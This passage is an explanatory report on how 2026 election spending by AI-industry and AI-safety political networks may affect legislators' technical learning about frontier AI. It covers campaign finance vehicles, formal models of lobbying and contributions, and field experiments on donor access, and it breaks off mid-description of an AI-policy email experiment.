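# How election spending by the AI industry and AI safety donors affects what legislators learn about AI

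## The spenders, the rules, and what counts as technical learning

In the 2026 United States elections, two networks of political committees spent tens of millions of dollars on races for Congress, hoping to shape the first national law on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress had not yet passed such a law when people voted. AI investors and the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supplied most of the money for one network, Leading the Future. The other, Public First, has backing from OpenAI's rival Anthropic and from people who worry about AI safety.

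Such a law would be part of frontier AI oversight, meaning the laws, hearings and investigations through which legislators check the developers of the most capable models. Legislators need some understanding of how the models behave and how they are tested to do this well. Election money might help them learn this, by paying for research or by making AI a subject that no office can ignore. It might also fill their calendars with meetings with one side's experts, or make them afraid to take up the subject. No study has yet measured which of these effects occurs with AI. The existing evidence comes from other industries and mostly from older kinds of political money, and how well it applies to AI depends partly on the legal form the money takes.

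### What the law allows

Federal law separates money given to a candidate from money spent independently of the candidate. Money given to a candidate is called hard money, and it can come from individuals or from a political action committee (PAC), which pools small sums from many people. The law caps every contribution. A company cannot give a federal candidate anything from its own treasury, but it can run a PAC that its employees contribute to.

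The second kind is the independent expenditure, an advertisement or mailing for or against a candidate that is made without coordinating with any campaign. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that companies may spend unlimited amounts this way. It reasoned that spending a candidate has no hand in cannot easily serve as payment for a favour. Two months later, a federal appeals court extended this reasoning to groups and struck down the limits on gifts to committees that make only independent expenditures, which are known as super PACs. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains that a super PAC cannot donate to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. It is exempt from the caps only if it follows these restrictions. If it planned an advertisement with a campaign, the cost would count as a gift to the candidate,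 and the caps would apply.

How independent the spending is in practice is disputed. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits, calls for stronger rules on independence and better enforcement. News reports also blur the distinction between independent spending and donations. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) describes Public First's committees as "donating" to several candidates, but a super PAC can lawfully buy advertising on a candidate's behalf, not donate to the candidate.

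The third kind of spender, alongside the committees, is the nonprofit advocacy group, or 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code. It can lobby, commission research and run "issue ads" that name a candidate and comment on their record. According to the Washington news site NOTUS, if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group must file only a yearly tax return showing the total it raised. It does not have to name its donors. It can also give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the source. Deseret News (2026) describes a case in Utah in which a super PAC that bought nearly $880,000 of advertising in a week drew its funds from the nonprofit side of Public First.

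| Vehicle | Where its money comes from | What it can do with it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | Individuals, up to $5,000 a year each | Give a candidate up to $5,000 per election | Donors and gifts |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions, nonprofits; no limit | Make independent expenditures | Donors and spending, but only the nonprofit's name where a nonprofit gave |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | The same sources; no limit | Lobby, do research, run issue ads, fund super PACs | A yearly total |

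Most of the AI money in 2026 went through the second and third rows, so the legislators who benefit from it never receive it and have no contribution to thank a donor for. A super PAC can also spend millions attacking one person, which a hard-money donor can hardly do. Both differences matter when applying older findings about donors and legislators, since many of those findings concern hard money.

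### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future came first, in August 2025. Its launch announcement, which Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprinted, claimed more than $100 million in commitments. The supporters it listed were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Its leaders are the political strategists Zac Moffatt, whose firm works for Republicans, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. The lead super PAC has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic arm, Think Big. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described as a vehicle for issue advertisements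 favouring federal over state regulation.

The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Only about $51 million of that appears in the year-end federal filings that NOTUS reported for the three super PACs, which gives some idea of how much of such an operation's money the public cannot trace. The Brockmans together gave $25 million of it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, together gave another $25 million, and by the election each had given a total of $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Some accounts instead credit $50 million to the firm, but this is probably the same money and should not be counted twice.

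OpenAI is not a listed donor. Brockman described the gift as personal, and the company wrote in June 2026 that no outside political group speaks for it. Ten days later, Brockman told staff that the couple had no plans to give more, although Leading the Future had announced a second $25 million from them. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) also reports that a group of OpenAI employees promised more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC.

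Two former members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, announced Public First in late November 2025 with the stated aim of countering the industry's $100 million, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New bipartisan super PAC network aims to put the brakes on AI*. The network centres on a nonprofit, Public First Action, and includes three super PACs: Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. By the end of June 2026, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

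On February 12, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action for public education about AI and the promotion of safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). On July 21, it announced another $20 million, bringing the total to $40 million, and said that the money from both gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", whether federal, state or local (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC on the same side, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

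If Public First Action has kept to the condition, Anthropic's corporate money has paid for none of the network's campaign advertisements. But the condition has a limited effect, because a nonprofit that can cover its educational work with one donor's money can send other donors' money to its super PACs. Most of those other donors are unknown. Citation Needed, a tracking project by the writer Molly White, describes the network as funded mainly by Anthropic, but by the nonprofit's own figures Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of the total by the end of June. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI and Google are among the other donors.

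The labels "industry" and "safety" are handy but fit the two networks poorly. Anthropic builds frontier models and competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and capital, and the Campaign Legal Center groups the two companies as "Big AI". According to White's project, critics see Anthropic's favoured policies as good for its business, while Anthropic answers that those policies would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. Both claims could be true. Each network has at least one frontier developer, or people close to one, among its backers, so neither is a disinterested source for legislators on how dangerous the models are or how costly a given rule would be.

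Leading the Future and Public First also agree on more than their advertisements suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. Both also talk about keeping the United States ahead of China. They differ most on preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by federal law. Leading the Future wants a single set of national rules. Public First has fought attempts to override the states, but Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress produced a "comprehensive federal approach". Vlasto, speaking for Leading the Future, denied being against state laws and pointed to the network's support for the final version of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for AI developers. Their disagreement over preemption seems to be about what Congress must enact before it may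 override state laws.

The dispute over preemption affects which legislators need to learn about AI. If Congress preempts state AI laws, its members and their aides will make most of the technical judgments. If it doesn't, legislators in the fifty states will share that work, many of them with very small staffs.

### Learning, and agreeing

Technical learning is what legislators and their staff do to understand how a technology works. Nobody can observe understanding directly, but three kinds of behaviour leave evidence.

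An office seeks information when it asks for briefings, meets researchers, or requests reports from bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. One could count those contacts from calendars, witness lists and published requests, and record what share of them involved someone with no stake in the outcome. The share matters because an office with many contacts may be hearing the same thing from several lobbyists.

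Staff expertise depends on who works on AI in the office and what they knew before they arrived. The House publishes its payroll, so a researcher could match aides' names with their education and past jobs, and track how long the technically trained ones stay. This measure can also mislead, because an aide who came from an AI company, or expects to join one, brings loyalties along with knowledge.

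Engagement with technical arguments is closest to what oversight needs and hardest to score. A researcher could ask readers who do not know the legislator's name, party or donors to mark whether each hearing question, amendment or letter deals with how a system or a test works. Even a good score would leave some doubt about what the legislator had learned, because a lobbyist may have written the text.

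None of the three requires the legislator to side with anyone. A member who studies the evidence on model testing has learned even if they then vote against a testing mandate, and a member can vote for the mandate because of a pledge without learning anything. The spenders tend to treat learning and agreement as the same thing. Moffatt and Vlasto promised help to "candidates who grasp the stakes", by which they plainly meant candidates who share Leading the Future's view of them. In its February announcement, Anthropic regretted the lack of organised support for "politicians who understand what's at stake in AI development" and listed the policies such people would favour. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that Public First Action sent candidates a questionnaire on transparency, whistleblowers, national security risks and the balance between state and federal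 rules. A campaign aide could fill it in convincingly in an afternoon, so the answers would be decent evidence of a candidate's position but almost no evidence of the candidate's knowledge.

Legislators would use technical knowledge to settle the details of even a simple bill. Suppose a bill orders developers of the most capable models to publish a safety plan and report dangerous incidents to the government. Someone has to decide which models it covers, what a plan must contain, and what counts as an incident. A threshold based on the amount of computing power used in training is easy to check, but it goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. If a model fails a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw it out. A plan that reports only the result would not show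 which. Defining incidents as only events that caused harm would leave the government unaware of near misses, but including every odd output would make the important reports hard to find. A short reporting deadline would give the government early warning, but from people who do not yet know what went wrong.

Two legislators who understand all of this equally well could still vote differently, because one worries more about delay and the other more about risk. But a legislator who has not thought about the threshold or the definition cannot tell whether a lobbyist's amendment fixes the bill or makes it ineffective.

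### How money could reach what legislators know

There are five plausible routes from election spending to technical learning, and they do not all point the same way.

- Access means a meeting or other contact with a legislator or senior aide. If spending opens doors, the spenders' experts get hours that other experts do not. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that works to reduce the role of money in politics, says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that such spending "helps shape who is at the table". The companies pay for ordinary lobbying as well: in the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.56 million on it and OpenAI $1.02 million.
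- A legislative subsidy is research, drafting and other work that a lobby does for legislators who already share its aims. Leading the Future's launch announcement assigned "proactive policy development" to its nonprofits, and Anthropic's restricted gifts can pay for policy work at Public First Action. An overworked office might learn a good deal from such help, nearly all of it from one side.
- The selection effect works through who wins. Money changes what a legislature knows if it seats people who know more, or less, than the people they beat. Neither network picks candidates for their technical knowledge as such, so the effect could go in either direction.
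- Deterrence requires no spending in a legislator's own race. White told Michigan Public that whichever side won would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". Fear of that kind would presumably show first in what legislators propose, since reading a report attracts no attack advertisements. An office that has given up on proposing anything, however, has less reason to read the report.
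- Public attention is the route on which money might defeat its own purpose. The blogger danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, argued that a fight between two very large super PACs is itself news. It makes voters weigh AI more heavily, and so pushes politicians towards what voters want and away from what donors want. That may well get AI onto more legislators' agendas. Whether it gets them any further than a popular position is another matter, because voters who want AI regulated have rarely formed a view on what should count as an incident.

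## Formal models: when money adds to a legislator's information and when it replaces it

Economists and political scientists have turned several of these routes into formal models. Each model is a small game in which the theorist lists the players, what they want and know, and the order in which they move, then works out what each would do if all of them expected the others to act in their own interest. The result shows which assumptions a claim depends on, though it can't show how real legislators behave. That is useful here because the claims conflict. In some models political money leaves a legislator perfectly informed, and in others it rewards the legislator for staying ignorant. None of the models is about AI, and most of them describe money that goes straight to politicians.

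### Paying for a hearing

The most charitable view of campaign contributions is that they buy only a hearing. Austen-Smith (1995), in *Campaign Contributions and Access*, pointed out a problem with the simple version of this view. A legislator who knows what every group wants will presumably listen for free to groups that share their aims, so only groups that disagree have a reason to pay. But researchers have generally found that groups give most to legislators who already agree with them.

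Austen-Smith answered by assuming that the legislator isn't sure what a group wants. The group first decides whether to contribute. The legislator sees the gift, draws some conclusion about the group's aims, and decides whether to let the group present what it knows. If groups with aims similar to the legislator's will make the gift and groups with opposed aims won't, the gift gives the legislator some evidence about whom to trust. If both kinds of group would give the same amount, the gift doesn't help the legislator learn whom to trust.

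Cotton (2015), in *Competing for Attention*, went further and argued that selling access to the highest bidder can be good for policy. In the model, a policymaker chooses among proposals from several interest groups, one from each. Each group knows how good its own proposal is, but the policymaker does not. The groups all pay at the same time, and none gets a refund. The policymaker then studies the highest bidder's proposal, learns its true quality, and adopts one proposal, not necessarily the one they studied.

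As an invented example, suppose two groups each value adoption at $100,000, and the quality of each proposal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A group with a proposal of quality 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of having the better one, so it would pay up to $80,000 to compete. A group at 0.5 would pay at most $50,000. (In general, the ceiling is v × F(q)^(n−1), where v is the value of adoption, n is the number of groups and F(q) is the chance that any one rival's proposal is worse than one of quality q.) In the equilibrium with the highest payments, each group pays exactly its ceiling. The policymaker can then work out the quality of both proposals from the payments, including the one they never examined. A group with a weak proposal gains nothing by bidding high, because the policymaker closely examines the winner's proposal.

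The result depends on the policymaker looking closely at proposals. Cotton shows that if the policymaker never studied any, every group would want to pay as though it had the best proposal, and the payments would reveal nothing. Legislators therefore can't use the result to justify relying on payments instead of doing the technical work. The result also assumes that an office can judge a proposal correctly once it has studied it. That is a demanding assumption for frontier AI, where many offices may have nobody who can tell a good test of a model from a poor one.

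Differences in wealth cause more trouble. A policymaker who can see what each group can afford and stands to gain can adjust for it by asking more of an oil company than of a neighbourhood charity. If they can't see it, a payment of $80,000 might come from a group with an excellent proposal or from one with twice the stake and a proposal half as good. Cotton accepts that the policymaker then learns the quality only of the proposals they study. Tight budgets and legal caps also make payments less informative, because every group with a fairly good proposal pays the maximum and the policymaker can't rank them. A payment is therefore decent evidence of a good proposal only when the legislator knows roughly what each group could afford and stood to gain, and checks at least some of the proposals, and is otherwise mainly evidence of money.

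How a legislator sells access also affects what the legislator learns. In Austen-Smith (1998), *Allocating Access for Information and Contributions*, the legislator must trade off granting access for information against granting it for contributions. Cotton notes that a policymaker who sets a fixed price for access in this way does not become fully informed. Austen-Smith (1997), *Endogenous Informational Lobbying*, found that what the legislator hears can also be one-sided simply because some people are more willing than others to pay for access.

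Experiments such as the one by Kalla and Broockman can test whether donors get more meetings. Statistics on contributions and policy outcomes won't settle how money influences policy because, as Cotton observes, the two would be correlated whether money bought policy or groups with better arguments paid more for a hearing.

### Paying instead of explaining

An interest group that can offer a policymaker either money or evidence may decide that money alone is the cheaper way to win support. Bennedsen and Feldmann (2006), in *Informational lobbying and political contributions*, studied a game in which interest groups first choose whether to look for information about a policy and then offer contributions to the policymaker, who decides. In their model, if a group commissions research and then has no findings to show, the policymaker suspects that the findings were bad, thinks less of the group's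 policy than before, and wants a larger contribution to support it. A group that never looked avoids this suspicion and can win support with a smaller contribution.

Money replaces information in this game when contributions are cheap compared with the risk of an unhelpful finding. An earlier version, Bennedsen and Feldmann (2000), concluded that a group with extreme preferences may rely on contributions alone, and that competition between groups reduces the search for information. If that second result carried over to AI, a second network would not guarantee better research. For instance, a network might avoid funding a study of what an incident-reporting rule would cost companies if it feared that the answer would help the other side.

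Other theorists have reached less pessimistic results with similar game-theoretic models. Dahm and Porteiro (2005), in *Informational Lobbying under the Shadow of Political Pressure*, found that the mere availability of pressure, such as contributions or issue ads, can stop a group from providing information. But it can also make pressure and information complements, so that a group uses them together. Whether money crowds out evidence seems to depend on details that nobody has measured for AI.

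In these games the interest groups control what the policymaker knows. *Clueless Politicians* (Cotton and Li, 2016) gives the politician that control, which is probably more realistic, since no lobby can force a legislator to become an expert. The politician first decides how much to find out about a reform. Two groups, one for the reform and one for the status quo, then offer contributions that depend on which option the politician chooses. The politician picks the one that gives the better combination of policy and money. Research takes no money or effort in this model, so a politician who remains ignorant has some other reason.

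An example shows why. Each group would pay up to 10 to get its way, and the politician thinks the reform is equally likely to be 4 better or 4 worse than the status quo, in the same units. A politician who does no research expects the two options to be equally good, so the groups bid each other up to 10.

Now suppose the politician learns whether the reform is good. If it is good, its supporters need to offer only 6, because the politician values the policy itself at 4, and the total is again 10. If it is bad, its opponents need to offer only 6 to keep the status quo, which brings the politician no extra benefit, so the total is 6. The informed politician gets 8 on average, while the uninformed one gets 10.

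If the stakes of the reform rise from 4 to 30, the politician does better by becoming informed. Staying ignorant still brings in 10. An informed politician collects no money, because an offer of 10 could not change the decision, but gains 30 half the time, or 15 on average. Politicians in this model therefore study the issues that matter most to them or their voters, and stay ignorant about issues that donors care about more than voters do. Cotton and Li name technology as one sector where donors' willingness to pay may be high enough to keep politicians ignorant.

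Cotton and Li conclude that contribution limits can make politicians better informed, because politicians then gain less by staying uninformed. When interest groups control the information, limits can instead leave politicians less informed by discouraging the groups from producing evidence. As loose support for their account, Cotton and Li note that the Congressional Research Service shrank from 849 staff to 679 between 1980 and 2010, while PAC contributions to members of Congress rose from $158.6 million to $441.7 million, adjusted for inflation. Many other things changed over those thirty years, and they leave the connection for others to investigate.

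### Doing the office's work

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if they are trying to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that most lobbying is instead meant to help those legislators get more done.

In this model, a legislator cares about several issues, some more than others. Influencing any of them takes work, and the legislator has too little time and staff to work on them all. A lobbyist specialises in one or two issues, picks a legislator who already shares the group's goal, and offers policy analysis, drafting and intelligence about where other members stand. The legislator then decides how to divide the office's effort, and nobody's preferences change.

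Hall and Deardorff compare lobbyists' help to two kinds of government grant. Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on AI. If a lobbyist writes a speech that the member had already planned to give, the help works like a simple grant. The office saves perhaps 5 hours and can spend most of them on farm policy. Hall and Deardorff think the help more often resembles a matching grant, which pays out only as the recipient puts in resources too. For example, the lobbyist brings an idea for an amendment, and the member tells an aide to set other work aside and develop it. AI might then get 18 hours, and other issues would lose 8.

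On this account, allies learn more about the issue and do more about it, especially those who care most and those in productive positions, such as committee leaders with professional staff. Undecided members and opponents get little help. Since each lobby works with its own friends, a fight between two lobbies may not expose any single office to both sides. The information an ally's office gets may be one-sided, but it is probably fairly accurate, because a lobbyist has little reason to mislead someone with the same goal.

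Money given to candidates plays a small part in this account. Hall and Deardorff suspect that a contribution mostly confirms that a group and a legislator share a goal, or gets a phone call returned, and that it buys access only to allies. They point out that public interest groups with no election money also get access to legislators, because they can do the same sort of work. The theory explains this and why groups tend to lobby their allies, but Hall and Deardorff built it to explain those patterns, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be. Records of what legislators do in committee offer a better test.

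Outside help can also displace an office's own research. Cotton and Dellis (2015) modelled lobbying and found that even purely informational lobbying can leave a policymaker worse informed. It can draw attention to less important issues that have active lobbies, and it can crowd out research the policymaker would otherwise have done. In Ellis and Groll's *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, policymakers also act strategically to induce lobbies to help. For example, an office might leave a technical analysis undone because it expects a lobby to supply one.

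The subsidy theory may fit AI less well than it seems to. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists will try to change a legislator's mind when the legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is likely to decide the matter, and the outcome is in doubt, but they think this combination is rare. It might be fairly common with AI, because the issue is new, many members have no settled view, and a floor vote on preemption could be close. In that case lobbyists would also approach undecided members, though more to persuade them than to help with their work.

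### Spending that never happens

A group that can spend against a legislator may influence them without doing so. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) offers an explanation for why industries that gain so much from government give so little to politicians. US sugar producers, for example, gained more than $1 billion from federal protection in 1998 but contributed $2.8 million over the whole two-year election cycle.

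The game has one interest group and two candidates. The group first announces what it will give each candidate, depending on what both of them promise. The candidates then choose at the same time how far to support the group's policy, and the group pays as announced. Voters dislike the policy but also respond to campaign spending, and the candidates only want to win. Because each offer depends on both candidates' positions, rather than only the recipient's as in older models, the group can threaten to fund the opponent of any candidate who refuses.

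Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give the weaker one $10,000 if the stronger refuses. The stronger candidate will offer as much support as a $12,000 gift would have bought in the older models. The weaker one faces a similar threat and offers about $8,000 worth of support. The public record shows only the $2,000 gift. The group does even better in a close race, because both candidates comply without receiving any money. In a lopsided race, it concentrates on the likely winner and makes a contribution.

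All of this depends on candidates believing the threat. Chamon and Kaplan guarantee this by assuming that the group will act as announced. Outside the model, a group would have to convince candidates, most obviously by carrying out a threat where other politicians can see it, a tactic for which the cryptocurrency industry later became known.

Chamon and Kaplan tested the model on House elections from 1984 to 1990. Groups that gave to both parties almost never gave to both candidates in the same race. Even in the closest races, such gifts made up only 7.4 percent of these groups' money. The groups also gave more to safe winners than to candidates in tight races. Both patterns fit the model, but a group that just wanted to be on good terms with the likely winner would behave in much the same way. Chamon and Kaplan have only anecdotes about the threats themselves, and they say that explicit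 threats are hard to document.

Chamon and Kaplan's calculation for the sugar industry shows how much legal limits matter. Eleven sugar PACs had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most each could give a candidate over a primary and a general election. Together they could have threatened to give $110,000 to every House winner's opponent, a total of $48 million across 435 seats, or 40 times what the PACs actually gave in House races. Chamon and Kaplan conclude that interest groups gained influence when the 2010 rulings freed independent expenditures from such caps. But large groups might respond by spending less, they argue, because a bigger threat reduces the need to spend.

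### From threats to learning

Everyone in Chamon and Kaplan's model already knows what the policy does, so nobody learns anything about it. A simple calculation with purely illustrative numbers helps extend the model from threats to learning.

Suppose that a legislator takes up an issue only if the gain from doing so, G, is greater than the effort of studying it, c, plus the expected loss from attack spending. The expected loss is qL, where q is the chance that taking up the issue draws an attack and L is the damage an attack would do. The legislator therefore takes up the issue if G > c + qL.

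Suppose G is 4 and c is 3. With no threat, the legislator takes up the issue because G exceeds c. A 5 percent chance of an attack that would do damage of 50 adds an expected loss of 2.5, which raises the total cost to 5.5, and the legislator drops the issue. Any chance above 2 percent would have been enough. If a hundred legislators were in this position, they would all drop the issue without the network attacking any of them. But the network would need to have attacked someone earlier for legislators to believe that the chance of an attack was 5 percent.

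A rival network can get the legislator to go ahead after all by cutting the expected loss from 2.5 to 0.5, which lowers the total cost to 3.5. It could promise to pay for advertising in the legislator's defence, so that an attack does damage of 10 instead of 50, or make an attack look so futile that its chance falls to 1 percent. A nonprofit could also bring the total to 3.5 without any election spending, by providing research help that cuts the study cost from 3 to 1.

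But this works only if the rival network protects legislators. If it only punishes them, it can make matters worse for a legislator who is undecided. Suppose the legislator thinks that study is equally likely to lead them to either side. With one network making threats, they risk an attack only if they conclude against its position, so their expected loss is 1.25. If a second network makes the same threat from the other side, their expected loss is 2.5 whatever they conclude. They can avoid both threats by leaving the subject alone.

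### Public engagement and private study

The calculation's main weakness is that it treats taking up an issue as a single act. A legislator can engage publicly, by introducing a bill, questioning a company at a hearing or publishing a letter, or study the issue privately, by reading reports, meeting researchers or asking the Congressional Research Service for a confidential memo. Attack advertisements draw on what a legislator has done in public, so nearly all of the expected loss comes from public engagement.

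A threatened legislator may therefore keep studying, or even study more. They may have to defend a past vote on AI or cast a new one they can't avoid. They may want to know whether a harmless-looking amendment would make a bill ineffective, or whether there is a position that neither network would attack. Suppose private study is worth 2 to an office that nobody threatens and 3.5 to one that expects a hostile advertisement about its record. If the effort of studying is 3 on the same scale, only the threatened office studies, but it still doesn't introduce its bill.

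Hall and Deardorff describe something close to this when they discuss campaigns that stir up a legislator's constituents. A legislator who strongly opposes what constituents want may become less active rather than change sides, so that voters find it harder to trace any harm back to the legislator. An advertising campaign about AI could likewise make a member less active in public without changing what the member thinks or knows.

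Privacy doesn't remove every reason to stay ignorant, however. Cotton and Li found that their main result still holds when only the politician sees the findings. Private study also has limits as a tool for oversight. A member who has privately learned how developers test their models may vote more sensibly or spot a bad clause in a draft, but won't have questioned any company about its tests in public.

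The distinction also affects how to read the evidence. If members introduced fewer AI bills and asked fewer questions at hearings after a wave of attack spending, that would be a sign of deterrence, but it would not show that they knew less. To find that out, researchers would need to know what the members' offices had been reading and whom they had been meeting.

### Direct gifts and super PACs

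Some of the assumptions in these models suit a cheque to a campaign, and others suit a committee that buys its own advertising.

| Assumption | Where it matters | Direct gifts | Super PACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislator receives the money | Austen-Smith; Cotton; Cotton and Li | Fits | Does not fit |
| A group with a better case can pay more | Cotton | Fits poorly, because of the caps | Lawful, but spending also depends on the race and the donors' wealth |
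| The group does legislative work for the office | Hall and Deardorff | Separate from the gift | Fits the allied nonprofits, not the super PACs |
| The group can do serious harm by funding the other side | Chamon and Kaplan | Fits poorly, because of the caps | Fits |

Cotton's optimistic result looks weak for both direct gifts and super PAC spending. The caps on direct gifts are low enough that many groups can give the maximum, so a legislator learns little from the size of a gift. Super PAC spending has no cap, but a network may put $2 million into a race because the race is close, and two couples or one investment firm can supply that much without having a better argument than anyone else. The two networks' opposition to each other is also a problem, because Cotton's groups each have private information about their own proposal. He says his framework doesn't cover opponents who both already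 know which policy would be best for the policymaker.

The incentive to stay ignorant that Cotton and Li model could be stronger with super PACs, because their spending has no limit. But a legislator doesn't receive a super PAC's money, and advertising is worth most in a competitive race, so a member with a safe seat would lose little by learning which side was right. The bidding in the model also depends on offers tied to a particular decision. Explicitly trading a decision for a direct contribution is illegal, and a super PAC can't plan its spending with the candidate. But it can publicly announce what sort of candidate it will support, and candidates can infer which decisions might win that support.

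The threat model fits super PACs best, because a super PAC can attack a candidate without anyone's cooperation. But Chamon and Kaplan model a general election with a single interest group, whereas AI has two opposed networks. Many members of Congress also hold seats that the other party has no real chance of winning, so the election they have reason to fear is their own party's primary. Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that groups often punish incumbents in primaries but leave primaries out of the model. The basic logic should still apply, because a group can fund a primary challenger just as it can fund an opponent from the other party.

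## Field experiments: who gets a meeting, and what legislators do with information

Field experiments can separate the effect of money or information from the tendency of like-minded donors and legislators to seek each other out. Researchers randomly choose which legislators' offices receive a particular message or briefing. With enough offices, those that receive it and those that don't should be alike on average in everything else, so a large difference in what they do afterwards is probably an effect of receiving it.

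A few political scientists have run field experiments on American politicians. Some varied what a politician's office knew about the people asking for a meeting, while others varied the information the office received, in one case about AI.

### Visitors described as donors

For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed the offices of 191 House members from one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill to ban it. Each email asked for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby and had all donated to political campaigns.

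Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into small groups with similar voting records, seniority and districts, then randomly chose one office from each group to learn about the donations. The requests to those 64 offices described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the requests to the other 127 described them as "local constituents". The requests were otherwise identical. They gave no names and did not identify who had received the donations, so an office could not know whether its own member had benefited.

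| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or higher | 30.7% | 37.5% | 17% |
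| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Offices that thought they were dealing with donors were about five times as likely to offer a meeting with the member or the chief of staff (8 of 64 offices, compared with 3 of 127). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because so few offices made the offer. A rough calculation puts the true difference between about 2 and 19 percentage points.

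Calling the visitors "donors" rather than "constituents" made no clear difference to whether they got a meeting. It mostly changed the rank of the person they met. That matters a good deal for influence, since a chief of staff can change what the office does. It may matter less for technical learning, because the person who reads a bill closely and drafts the hearing questions is often a legislative assistant, and "constituents" met people at about that level nearly as often as "donors" did.

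Kalla and Broockman list several possible reasons why the offices behaved as they did. Staff may have hoped for a donation, or wanted to discourage one to an opponent. They may have assumed that donors know more about policy, care more about the bill, or speak for other party activists. *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers*, a shorter account, adds that staff may have taken the mention of donations as an implicit threat. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it changed only the word "donors" and the phrases around it, and that word suggests all of them.

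If offices favour donors because they expect them to be well informed, a university AI researcher who makes their expertise clear might do just as well without donating. If offices are thinking about the next election, better credentials won't remove the researcher's disadvantage. A follow-up experiment could distinguish between these explanations by describing some visitors as chemists, some as donors and some as both.

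The experiment also did not measure what the officials learned in the meetings, and the visitors were activists making a request rather than specialists giving a briefing. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, but that is far too few legislators to show whether better access changed anyone's position.

In one respect, the finding applies to super PACs better than most research on hard money does. The offices responded to people who gave to campaigns in general, and a super PAC's backers are similar because the legislator never receives their money. Kalla and Broockman expect the effect to be larger for wealthy donors who hand over cheques in person, and they may be right. But a legislator might avoid being seen with people whose committee is advertising in the district, and the experiment can't rule that out.

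### Records requests to city halls

Other researchers have looked for the same favouritism and not found it. Kalla and Broockman list an earlier experiment on PACs and access, by Chin, Bond and Geva (2000), among the studies with null results.

In a much larger test in May 2019, three political scientists emailed council members in 1,392 municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. Each email, sent under an invented name, asked for a copy of every email the council member had received in the past week. The researchers randomly varied whether the sender claimed to be a frequent voter or a frequent political donor, and whether the email cited the state's freedom of information law and mentioned a lawyer.

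Calling oneself a donor did not help. The supposed donors were 1.2 percentage points less likely to get a reply and 1.3 points less likely to get the records, but chance could easily produce differences that small. The margin of error on replies was about 5 points either way, so the study could have missed a small advantage, though not a large one. Citing the law raised the reply rate by about 9 points and the share of senders who got the records by about 5 points.

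The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Congress, too, the donor label had no clear effect on whether people got any meeting at all. It affected whether they met with one of a few senior people, whose time an office has to ration. Answering a records request is clerical work that the law requires anyway, and most of the replies that identified their writer came from staff, not council members.

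The requests also differed in ways that could have hidden a real preference for donors. A dozen donors with a shared cause matter more to a politician than one stranger does, and a stranger who asks to read a week of a politician's email may be unwelcome however much they give. The municipal study is decent evidence that donor status doesn't speed up routine paperwork, but we can't infer much from it about whether a donor's expert would get an hour with a committee chair.

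### Emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, ran an experiment about AI. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, to invite legislators to a webinar that December.

Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave expert information, with a fact sheet. The control emails only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Each of the three types came in two framings, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics.

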